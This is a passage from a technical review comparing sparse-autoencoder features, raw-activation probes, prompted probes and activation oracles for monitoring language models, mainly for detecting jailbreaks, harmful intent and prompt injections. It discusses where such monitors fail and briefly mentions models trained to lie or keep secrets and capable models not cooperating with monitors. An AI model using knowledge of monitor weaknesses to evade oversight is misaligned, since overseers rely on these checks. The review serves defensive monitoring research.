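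| Digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Person is a singer | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.862 | 0.928 |
| Average | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

On hate speech, the task in this sample closest to misuse, max-pooled SAE features clearly beat the last-token probe, and the attention probe beat both. On medical texts about digestive diseases, the SAE features did best. On identifying whether a person is a singer, the last-token probe beat both pooling methods. The attention probe's average advantage over the last-token probe is only 0.006, partly because many of the tasks are so easy that every method scores close to 1. For a new task, it makes sense to train both probes and choose by validation score.

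The researchers pooled SAE features only by mean or maximum, while the raw-activation probe could learn its token weights. They did not train an attention probe on SAE features, so part of the remaining difference could still come from pooling. They also state that coordinate-wise max pooling of raw activations works poorly, but the results table they cite has no column for it. Tillman and Mossing provide better experimental evidence on this point, having found that max pooling hurt their raw-activation classifiers.

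Another objection, from a commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, is that the study used the same layer for every task. The commenter argued that if a model represents a concept with a few clear features at some other layer, a classifier limited to a few SAE features will perform poorly at the chosen layer, whereas an ordinary probe can combine many weakly related signals. Someone replied that this favours ordinary probes somewhat but probably wouldn't make a big difference. Repeating the quiver test with several layers for each method would show how much the choice of layer matters.

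### Newer SAEs and massive activations

Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better, so the poor results might apply only to older ones. To check, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs with about 16,000 features for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The designs included the original ReLU design, TopK, JumpReLU, and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes. For each design, they used the sparsity level with the best average test AUROC. Classifiers using 16 features did slightly better with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

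A wider benchmark supports the same conclusion. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, 2025) provides a standard set of tests for comparing SAE designs. According to the 113-dataset study, newer designs bring no consistent improvement on most of the benchmark's practical tasks.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) identified a flaw in many SAEs. A few activation values in a language model can be so large that, in the middle layers, a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance. SAEs trained from different random starting points use different features to rebuild this direction. Rebuilding it also makes standard measures of reconstruction look much better than they should. One set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

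Delisle and Tan correct this by removing the dominant direction before the SAE encodes the activation and adding it back afterwards. If the flaw also made SAE classifiers less accurate, the correction should have improved them. They tested this on eight language models and four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, using 20 features and averaging over tokens. The correction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 80.1%, while a probe on raw activations with the same averaging reached 86.4%. With 100 features, both versions of the SAE classifier reached 83.9%. The raw-activation probe stayed ahead in all eight models. The correction had a clearly larger effect in one case, raising accuracy for the small model Pythia-160M from 55.9% to 61.8% with last-token features.

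The dominant direction seems to contain little information about these labels. Removing it from the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B left the ordinary probe's accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.6%. The SAEs in this experiment were small and trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, compared with billions for Gemma Scope, so better SAEs might narrow the gap to raw activations. The correction is unlikely to change the results on the 113 datasets, because the flaw barely affects Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. In those collections, the share of variance that the SAEs miss is typically only 2–5% higher outside the dominant direction than overall.

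## Combining SAE features with raw activations on jailbroken prompts

If a classifier on SAE features misses information that a raw-activation probe can use, an obvious fix is to give it both inputs. Bricken and colleagues tried a version of this on prompts about biological weapons. They added a score computed from the SAE's residual, and the resulting classifier matched one using raw activations. Jailbroken prompts are a harder test because the same harmful request can be disguised in many ways. On these prompts too, adding raw activations usually improves an SAE classifier a lot, but there is no convincing evidence that adding SAE features improves a raw-activation probe.

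### Harmful intent in unfamiliar disguises

In their Google DeepMind research notes, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. The classifier had to recognise harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even when a request used a type of jailbreak absent from its training data. They labelled each request by its intent, whether or not the model refused it.

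The training data combined harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks, including role-play scenarios and a string of characters that an algorithm optimised to prevent refusals. They also created harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. This gave them 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

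The 3,850 examples in the shifted test set came from other sources. They included harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, two jailbreaks absent from training, and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters. When the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training data to make the test harder.

A linear probe on the raw activations at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. The researchers had not expected such a simple classifier to do so well.

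A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, although the best single feature came close to the raw-activation probe in some cases. Classifiers with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on the shifted ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They selected features in two ways, by the gap between class means and by an L1-penalised regression, and got similar results, so the selection rule probably did not cause the weaker performance.

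Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also trained SAEs on chat data from scratch, reset some features so they could learn new concepts, and added the classifier's training prompts to the SAEs' data. None of these variations made a clear difference, though the measurements may have been too noisy to show one.

Pooling can't explain the gap either, since taking the maximum over all tokens was only slightly better than using the token that ends the user's turn, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole request there. The researchers avoided very long jailbreaks to save time, so this result may not hold for long prompts.

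The raw-activation probe scored nearly perfectly, so the experiment could show an SAE classifier doing worse but could not show any method doing measurably better. Smith and colleagues did not report a classifier that received both SAE features and raw activations, and this dataset would have been a poor test of whether combining them helps.

### What a probe loses when it reads the reconstruction

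An SAE classifier with 20 features could do badly because the SAE loses information or because 20 features are too few. To separate these causes, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which uses every active feature. The values below show how far these probes fell short of a probe on the original activations, presumably measured in AUROC.

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Shifted test data |
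|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the shifted data, the raw-activation probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs. A drop of 0.048 in AUC raises this to about 1 in 20.

A limit on the number of features can't cause this loss. Since x̂ = D f + d, a probe with weights w computes

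w · x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ (w · Dᵢ) + w · d,

where Dᵢ is the direction of feature i. This is a linear classifier on all the features at once. It is not quite the best possible one, because the weight on each feature has to equal w · Dᵢ and can't vary freely. The features may therefore contain slightly more usable information than the reconstruction does.

The loss on familiar data was tiny, so the SAE can't have removed every sign of harmful intent. A likely explanation is that the training datasets contain several clues to the right label, any of which is enough to classify familiar prompts. The SAE may preserve some of these clues well but weaken the ones that still work when the jailbreak changes.

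### Why a few features transferred badly

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a classifier can learn. Noise is peculiar to the individual training examples. A spurious correlation holds throughout the training datasets but not elsewhere, and a true signal holds everywhere. Both types of classifier did almost perfectly on new examples from the training datasets, so neither had learned much noise. The SAE classifiers must have relied more on spurious correlations, for which the researchers suggest four possible reasons:

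- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even for a perfect SAE. It depends partly on the values of whoever writes the labels.
- It may be a simple combination, but of concepts that the SAE's features represent only in a blurred form.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the classifier has to approximate them with other features.
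- The dictionary may represent spurious clues as clearly as real ones, in which case choosing only a few features does not favour the real ones.

They suspect that several of these are true. Better SAEs could fix the blurred features and the missing directions, but not the first problem. The first explanation is also hard to reconcile with the raw-activation probe, which found a single direction that worked almost perfectly on unfamiliar jailbreaks. It can't explain the loss in the reconstruction experiment either, because the classifier could use all the features there, so lost or distorted information must account for at least part of the gap.

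If the fourth explanation were the main one, people could improve an SAE classifier by reading its features and deleting the irrelevant ones. Smith and colleagues had already done something similar to their data. In an early version of the dataset, a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the classes, because Alpaca contained questions while all the harmful examples were instructions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the raw-activation probe generalise better too.

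Disguises may also change which features are active. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how changes to a text affect its active features, using 1,000 ordinary prompts and 27 SAEs for eight language models. They recorded the features at the end of a phrase, changed the surrounding text or made small edits to the phrase, and recorded the features again. About 46% of the active features were new after they added an unrelated sentence, compared with only 13% after they replaced a few words. A jailbreak often surrounds a request with a lot of text, so it could plausibly change the features at least as much as the unrelated sentence did.

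Mei and Ma trained harmfulness classifiers on SAE features for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Altering the prompts changed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions. Restoring a small set of features, typically about 20, to their original values corrected around 72% of the errors on altered prompts, so a few unstable features can cause many of these errors. The experiments covered only SAE features, so we can't conclude from them whether raw activations are more stable.

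### How a small but useful direction can disappear

Representing a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may do little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first depends on the topic and varies a lot, while the second is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Suppose also that the SAE has two dictionary entries, can use only one of them per token, and has its constants fixed at zero. The best dictionary for reconstruction then contains the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0):

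| Prompt | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, topic A | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| Harmless, topic A | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| Harmful, topic B | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) | 1 |
| Harmless, topic B | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) | 1 |

Each activation has a squared length of 101, so the SAE explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance. But within each topic, the harmful and harmless prompts have identical reconstructions, and a classifier on the features cannot exceed an AUROC of 0.5. A raw-activation probe with weights (0, 1) separates the classes perfectly. A dictionary with the directions (0, 1) and (0, −1) would separate them too, but it would explain only 1% of the variance, so training would not produce it.

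With four entries, the SAE could represent each activation exactly and keep the distinction. Real SAEs have many thousands of entries, but the model may represent even more concepts, and rare ones are less likely to get an entry. An entry that removes a squared error of m on a fraction p of tokens reduces the average error by p × m. If an entry for a dangerous subject removes an error of 25 on one token in 100,000, the average falls by 0.00025. An entry that removes an error of only 1, but on one token in 100, reduces the average by 0.01, which is 40 times as much.

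Korznikov and colleagues found this preference for frequent features in artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. SAEs of four designs explained 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (which applies TopK's limit across a batch of examples) recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

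When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still recovered almost none, so frequency was not the only problem. The choice of SAE design could therefore matter for a monitor, although artificial activations made of randomly chosen directions may differ a great deal from a language model's.

This preference probably puts harmful content, among other subjects, at a disadvantage. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe safety as "a low-frequency concept domain". The preference would also explain why SAEs trained on extra biology text or chat data gave better classifiers. But if rarity were the whole explanation, adding the classifier's own prompts to the SAE's training data should have helped Smith and colleagues more than it did.

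### SAEGuardBench and a score below chance

A 2026 benchmark called SAEGuardBench found much larger gaps between SAE features and raw activations. Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, compared eight detection methods on six datasets and four language models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. The raw-activation probe had the higher AUROC on every model:

| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
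|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman reports that the gap persisted at other layers, with larger SAE dictionaries, with nonlinear classifiers, and when the classifiers were transferred to other data.

The score of 0.477 for Llama 3.1 8B is below chance. A trained classifier can score slightly below chance if its features contain no useful information, if the pattern it learned reverses in the test data, or if there is a mistake in the setup. Other researchers obtained far better results from SAE features of the same model. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found an AUROC of 0.838 in tests on entire datasets excluded from training. Mei and Ma's classifiers stayed above 0.90 on altered prompts for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, although their training and test prompts came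 from one dataset, which makes the task easier.

One possible mistake in SAEGuardBench is a failure to rescale the activations before passing them to the SAEs. Mei and Ma mention that the Llama Scope SAEs require this step. Without it, an SAE's thresholds would turn the wrong features on or off. This is a guess, because the SAEGuardBench project page does not identify its SAEs. The page also doesn't name the six datasets or give error bars, and the work is a preprint by a single author.

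Even without Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmark's three other models support the general finding that raw activations do better. The size of the gap is less reliable. In the study of 113 datasets, the average difference between SAE features and raw activations at the last token was 0.015, compared with more than 0.2 for both Gemma models here. Jailbreaks may be unusually difficult for SAE features, or better-built SAE classifiers may have reduced the difference.

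Rahman argues that the gap arises because the reconstruction objective discards low-variance directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts. As evidence, the project page reports a principal component analysis of a "safety subspace", a small set of directions related to safety. The second component accounts for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction and 58% of the variance in the residual.

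These percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't show that most of the direction was lost. Suppose the total variance in this subspace were 90 for the reconstruction and 10 for the residual. The direction would then account for 11.7 (13% of 90) in the reconstruction and 5.8 (58% of 10) in the residual, so the reconstruction would still contain more of it. Training the same probe on the activation, the reconstruction and the residual would test the explanation more directly.

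### Shortcuts in malicious-prompt datasets

Jailbreak benchmarks usually take their harmful and harmless prompts from different sources, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognising its source from the format or style. Fomin measured how much this inflates test scores, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails that a model has to process. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier that recognised any of these 11 could label its prompts correctly.

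In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes examples to both training and testing, a raw-activation probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then held out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the held-out one. Pooled across all the held-out datasets, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For three other language models, it fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

SAE features reveal the source of a prompt at least as clearly as raw activations do. At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier could name the dataset from the SAE features with 96.6% accuracy and from the raw activations with 86.4%. To find the features responsible, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset was missing:

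retention(j) = minimum over datasets i of (weight of j without dataset i ÷ weight of j with all datasets).

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 1.8 when one dataset is left out and to 0.06 when another is left out, its retention is 0.03. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted SAE features for Llama 3.1 8B and 22 of the 50 for Gemma 3 27B were shortcuts. For Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% at a threshold of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

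Removing the shortcut features hardly improved the classifiers. Removing the 14 Llama features changed the AUROC by 0.001, apparently because other features contained the same information. Removing the 22 Gemma features raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. This makes it doubtful that people could fix an SAE classifier just by reading its features and removing the suspicious ones.

Raw activations have a similar problem. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, the raw-activation probe's accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a classifier can't discard information about the dataset without also losing some about the attack.

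On missing datasets, the SAE classifier for Llama 3.1 8B did worse overall than the raw-activation probe, with an AUROC of 0.838 against 0.912. The difference in layers, 27 for the SAE features and 31 for the raw activations, does not explain this gap. At layer 27, the raw-activation probe was still more accurate, at 82.3% against 74.5% for the SAE classifier.

The SAE classifier was less accurate than the layer-31 probe overall, but more accurate on nine of the 17 test datasets (Fomin merged a small password-extraction set into a much larger one). Weighted by size, BIPIA accounts for about 5.3 of the 7.3 percentage points between the two classifiers. This dataset has 15,000 mostly malicious prompts with instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. The probe's accuracy on it was 63.1%, compared with 26.1% for the SAE classifier.

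The result on BIPIA also depends heavily on the layer. The raw-activation probe was 59.9% accurate at layer 27 but only 14.2% at layer 25. An overall score can therefore reflect one large dataset and one choice of layer more than it reflects SAE features in general.

On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE classifier was more accurate than the raw-activation probe (76.2% against 68.3%). Part of this difference may come from the decision threshold. The probe's AUROC on this model was 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama, where its accuracy was over 80%. It apparently ranked the prompts well, but the fixed threshold of 0.5 was poorly suited to the new datasets. Comparing the two classifiers' AUROCs would show whether SAE features ranked the prompts better.

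### Can a hybrid beat the raw-activation probe?

The simplest hybrid joins the list of SAE features f to the raw activation x and fits one logistic regression to the combined list:

p = σ(w · f + u · x + b).

If all the weights in w are zero, the hybrid is an ordinary raw-activation probe, so without regularisation it can fit the training data at least as well as that probe. It can still do worse on new data, because thousands of additional inputs give it more ways to learn noise and dataset shortcuts.

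Raw activations can supply information that the SAE lost. The SAE computes its features from those activations, so the features add no new information, but they can make some information easier for a linear classifier to use. For example, a feature with a threshold can ignore weak values along a direction and respond only to strong ones, which a weighted sum of the raw coordinates can't do.

Rahman tested this kind of hybrid in SAEGuardBench and reports that it achieved 88% to 106% of the raw-activation probe's performance. If these are ratios of AUROCs, the 106% must come from Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 4B, because on the other two models it would imply an AUROC above 1. The hybrid would then have scored about 0.92 on Llama, compared with the raw-activation probe's 0.867, or about 0.98 on Gemma, compared with 0.922.

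That improvement would be useful, but it is the best of four results and has no published error bar. If the result is for Llama 3.1 8B, it comes from the model whose SAE features alone scored below chance. At the lower end of the range, adding SAE features lowered the raw-activation probe's AUROC by 12%.

The hybrid's advantage over the SAE classifier is much clearer. Even with a recovery of 88%, the hybrid would have scored 0.84 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.81 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B, well above the SAE features alone. At that recovery, it could have scored below the SAE features only on Llama 3.3 70B, where they already scored 0.949.

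Hybrids beat plain SAE feature classifiers, but they have not reliably beaten raw-activation probes. Bricken and colleagues' residual scheme only tied with them, and SAEGuardBench shows at most a few wins for hybrids, all unconfirmed.

A better test would use a task that raw-activation probes don't already solve, and repeat it on several random splits of the data. It should also check whether any gain depends on what the SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with some weights kept at their random starting values. On a standard set of tasks, classifiers using a few features from these SAEs scored almost as well as those using features from fully trained SAEs (0.69 against 0.72). If adding these partly random features to raw activations helped as much as adding fully trained ones, the improvement would come from the extra nonlinear inputs rather than from meaningful concepts.

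### Detecting with raw activations and explaining with SAE features

Rahman also proposes a way to use both representations without joining them in one classifier. The method, called InterpGuard, has two stages:

1. A linear probe on raw activations decides whether to flag the prompt.
2. For flagged prompts only, the SAE encodes the activations. The system then looks up published descriptions of the most active features on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, and shows them to the reviewer.

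InterpGuard's decision depends only on its first stage, a raw-activation probe, so it detects jailbreaks exactly as well as that probe, which had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets left out of training. Running the SAE only on flagged prompts also saves computation.

For the second stage, Rahman reports that 98% of harmful prompts had at least one safety-related concept among their ten most active features. Judging this figure requires knowing how often the same is true of harmless prompts, especially those the probe flags by mistake, since a question about the history of chemical weapons might well activate a weapons feature too.

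The SAE features describe the prompt but don't show why the probe flagged it. For example, the probe might react to a jailbreak's unusual formatting while the most active feature concerns weapons. A reviewer would then see a convincing explanation that had little to do with the probe's decision.

The equations for the SAE suggest a way to check. With r for the residual, x − x̂, the score of a raw-activation probe splits exactly into

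w · x + b = Σᵢ fᵢ (w · Dᵢ) + w · r + (w · d + b).

Each term fᵢ (w · Dᵢ) is one feature's contribution to the score, and w · r is the part that the SAE features don't account for. Ranking features by their contributions would make the explanation reflect the decision more closely, and a large w · r would show the reviewer that the list is incomplete. If Rahman is right that SAEs discard much of the information needed to detect jailbreaks, w · r should often be large.

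Dataset shortcuts can mislead a reviewer even when the contributions are correct. For SAE classifiers, Fomin multiplies each feature's contribution by its retention, so features whose weight depends on a single dataset rank lower. This changed the 20 highest-ranked features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out of the top 20 had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for their replacements. Fomin has not yet tested whether people find the new lists more useful.

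## Asking the model a question before reading its activations

The classifiers in the previous sections use what a model computed while processing a text for some other purpose. A prompted probe makes the model do extra computation first. The researcher appends a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", runs the model on the longer text, and trains a probe on the activation at the point where the answer would begin.

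Tillman and Mossing compared this method, called prompted probing, with SAE classifiers and ordinary raw-activation probes on a version of GPT-4o. Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples and generalised best to unfamiliar kinds of text. With plenty of training data, SAE classifiers did about as well, and they usually beat raw-activation probes that used only the last token. The results appear mostly as curves without exact AUROCs, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

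### Four tasks for GPT-4o

The test sets had the following sizes:

| Task | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 149 | 373 |
| Violence | 222 | 300 |
| Correctness of factual answers | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 871 | 835 |

The harassment and violence examples come from 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for OpenAI's content moderation. The passages include single prompts, whole conversations and fragments of conversations, some not in English. Each task uses a fifth of the passages, or 522, for testing. If harassment is as common in the remaining passages as in the test set, the largest training set for harassment contained only about 600 positive examples.

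The factual questions come from SimpleQA, a public dataset of questions chosen because GPT-4o found them difficult. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question from the same version of GPT-4o whose activations they probed. A language model with access to the correct answers marked each sampled answer. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times. No question appeared in both the training and test data.

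This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also means that every answer to a given question has the same label. A probe could therefore do well by recognising questions that GPT-4o can't answer, without detecting anything about the particular answer. That would be useful for warning users about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it would not show that the probe can detect when a model internally represents its statement as false.

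Tillman and Mossing's SAE had 64 active features per token. Unlike Bricken and colleagues, they did not train it on material chosen for the tasks, which makes their comparison fairer in that respect. All the classifiers used activations from about three quarters of the way through the model, where raw-activation probes did best with and without a question.

### How a prompted probe works

For a conversation that may contain violence, the procedure has four steps:

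1. Convert the conversation to plain text, replacing the special tags that mark each turn with ordinary "User" and "Assistant" labels, and put all of it into one new user message. The model then treats the conversation as material to evaluate rather than one to continue.
2. Add an instruction to say whether the passage contains violence, answering "Yes" or "No".
3. Run the model up to the point where its answer would begin, and save the activation of the last token.
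4. Train a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the saved activations of many labelled passages.

The model never has to write an answer. But the same prompt also provides a baseline that needs no labelled examples, which is to compare the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. These scores, called logits, are what the model converts into probabilities. Their difference is

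logit(Yes) − logit(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · z,

where z is the normalised activation after the last layer and each u is the model's output vector for one of the two words. (Some models also add constants or rescale the result.)

Asking the model is much like using a probe whose direction was fixed before anyone collected labels. A prompted probe instead learns its direction from the labels, and it can use an earlier layer. If the expert labellers distinguish rudeness from harassment differently than GPT-4o does, the probe can learn some of that difference.

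Tillman and Mossing adapted the idea from Linear Artificial Tomography, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. That method also asks the model about a concept, but it finds the direction without labels, by taking the differences between the activations of many pairs of texts and finding the direction along which these differences vary most. On GPT-4o, it was sometimes competitive with prompted probes when training data was scarce, but it never did better than simply asking the model.

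### Where to put the question, and what it costs

In a language model like GPT-4o, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model's activations throughout a passage can depend on a question only if the question comes first. If the question comes only afterwards, the model has to gather the relevant information from the passage while it processes the question.

Tillman and Mossing found that asking the question both before and after the passage worked only slightly better than asking it afterwards. They therefore asked it only afterwards in their main experiments, which takes less compute.

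The saving matters when a monitor checks for several kinds of content. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and each question adds 40. With a question before the passage, the model has to process the passage again for every category. With the question only at the end, it can process the passage once, store the intermediate results, and use them for each question:

| Categories | Tokens with separate passes | Tokens with a shared pass |
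|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 10,400 | 1,400 |
| 50 | 52,000 | 3,000 |

For 10 categories, the shared pass uses about 13% as many tokens. These are all in addition to the tokens in the original conversation, because the model must process the reformatted passage from the beginning. An ordinary raw-activation probe or an SAE classifier adds no tokens.

Appending the question to the original conversation would avoid repeating the passage, so this example would need only 400 new tokens. The model would then be continuing the conversation rather than evaluating a quoted text, which might change the activations. Anthropic's suffix probe, covered in the section on long prompts, also appends text.

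### How much training data each method needs

Prompted probes outperformed unprompted ones most when there were few labelled examples. As the training set grew, the gap narrowed and SAE classifiers with max pooling caught up. With enough data, even the ordinary last-token probe could outperform GPT-4o's yes-or-no answer.

The advantage over the model's own answer was especially large on SimpleQA. GPT-4o's activations evidently contained information about the correctness of its answers that the comparison between "Yes" and "No" did not capture.

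Tillman and Mossing added between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt before asking the question, but this did not improve the model's answers. On the moderation tasks, more examples tended to make the answers worse. The passages were often hundreds of tokens long, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o may have handled the long prompts poorly.

SAE classifiers did worse than last-token probes on film reviews when training data was scarce, apparently because they max-pooled features across tokens. Using SAE features from only the last token improved the results, probably because that token's activations already contained the review's sentiment and the other tokens mainly added noise.

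The researchers improved the last-token version further by using the encoder's provisional scores, before the activation function set most of them to zero. This classifier was competitive with the raw-activation probe. Keeping only 64 features per token had apparently removed useful information, some of which max pooling can recover by collecting features from many tokens. When the researchers pooled over all tokens, the provisional scores and the final feature values worked about equally well.

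### Unfamiliar languages and conversation formats

Tillman and Mossing also tested the two moderation tasks, harassment and violence, under two kinds of distribution shift, which gave four comparisons. For the first shift, they trained classifiers on English passages and tested them on other languages. For the second, they tested whether classifiers transferred between single prompts and conversations with several turns, though their description is inconsistent about which format they used for training.

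A classifier that is better on familiar data will often be better on unfamiliar data too. The researchers therefore trained each classifier on different amounts of data and compared methods that had similar scores on familiar data. SAE classifiers with max pooling did worse on unfamiliar data than the ordinary last-token probe in two of the four comparisons. Prompted probes matched or beat the last-token probe in all four.

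SAE classifiers struggled most when the language changed, whereas the methods performed more similarly when the format changed. The SAE classifiers may have relied on features tied to English words, like the "living room" feature that failed in French. Answering a question such as "Does the passage contain harassment?" instead requires the model to relate the passage's meaning to the concept named in the question, which GPT-4o can do in many languages.

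By contrast, Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE classifier did better than a raw-activation probe on translated and re-encoded prompts. They had added biology text to their SAE's training data, and they tested on synthetic prompts about one subject. Tillman and Mossing used a general SAE and passages labelled by experts, so their result is more relevant to ordinary content moderation.

### Why combining the methods added little

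Tillman and Mossing tested whether combining prompting with SAE features would improve on an ordinary probe more than either does alone. For harassment, they appended the question and trained classifiers on the resulting SAE features, either pooled over all tokens or taken from the last one. The best combination did only about as well as the SAE classifier with max pooling and no question.

Max pooling and asking the model a question seem to recover much the same information, so combining them adds little to using either alone. A passage may contain signs of harassment at several tokens. Max pooling collects these signs directly, while a question causes the model to gather them at the last token.

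In principle, prompting could do more than pooling, which can only combine information already in the passage's activations. A question makes the model do new computation, which can draw on knowledge in its weights that those activations lack. The two methods reached similar scores with plenty of data, so this extra knowledge may not have mattered much for these tasks.

The researchers also combined the prompted probe with the model's own answer. They trained the probe, kept its weights fixed, and trained a second classifier on two numbers: the probe's score and the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. This required no further passes through GPT-4o because the same prompt produces both numbers. The combination was about as good as the better of its two inputs. It might still be useful when a developer has too few labelled examples to know which input to trust.

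### What the comparison leaves out

The ordinary raw-activation probe may have been unusually weak in these experiments. Some passages stopped in the middle of a message, so their last token could be almost any word. With a prompted probe, the last token always comes just before the answer to the same question.

Some of the improvement might therefore come from reading the activations at a consistent position at the end of the text rather than from the question. A neutral instruction of the same length, such as a request to reply with one word, would help separate the two effects. If a probe on this neutral prompt did nearly as well, the wording of the question would matter less than it seems.

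The SAE classifier's advantage over the ordinary probe has a similar problem, because the classifier could use the whole passage while the probe used one token. Tillman and Mossing did not train an attention probe. In the study of 113 datasets, that kind of baseline removed most of the SAE classifiers' gains from pooling. The GPT-4o results are therefore good evidence that SAE features with max pooling beat a last-token probe on some tasks, but weak evidence that they beat raw activations in general.

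Small differences between the better methods may also be due to chance. For a classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 on the harassment test, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.02. The error in the difference between two classifiers is often smaller because they are tested on the same passages, but it is still too large for every gap between the curves to be meaningful.

Tillman and Mossing did not systematically compare these methods with a model trained specifically for moderation. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on a larger and different dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. They also didn't let GPT-4o reason before answering or put much effort into wording its prompts, so a stronger zero-shot baseline might have narrowed the gap.

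They worry that more capable models might not cooperate with the monitor when questioned about their own behaviour. They take the prompted probe's good results on SimpleQA as a sign that this is not yet a problem, but wrong answers on SimpleQA are not necessarily deliberate. Later work on lies, covered in the next section, provides some evidence on follow-up questions. For example, in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested models trained to lie. A probe trained on a follow-up question had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.52 and 0.50 for two earlier detectors and 0.50 for guessing.

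### Training a language model to describe activations

A prompted probe needs new labelled examples for each question. Some researchers have instead tried to train a language model that can answer any question about another model's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this task in 2024 and called it LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models for it on a wider range of data and called them activation oracles.

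An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. To ask it a question, the researchers save activations from the original model and write a prompt that contains one placeholder token for each of them, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

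The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so activations from different layers have a similar influence. The oracle then generates a text answer. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between its "Yes" and "No" logits can be used as a score.

The training data consisted of about 1 million examples with 65 million tokens, far less than Tillman and Mossing used for their SAE. The oracle learned to answer questions about system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation), to classify texts, and to predict the words before or after an activation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took the equivalent of 10 hours on one H100 chip. However, the oracle needs much more computation than the SAE each time someone uses it.

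Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. A linear probe that only separates two classes can't name an unknown word, so this result shows what oracles can add to an investigation but not whether they are better monitors.

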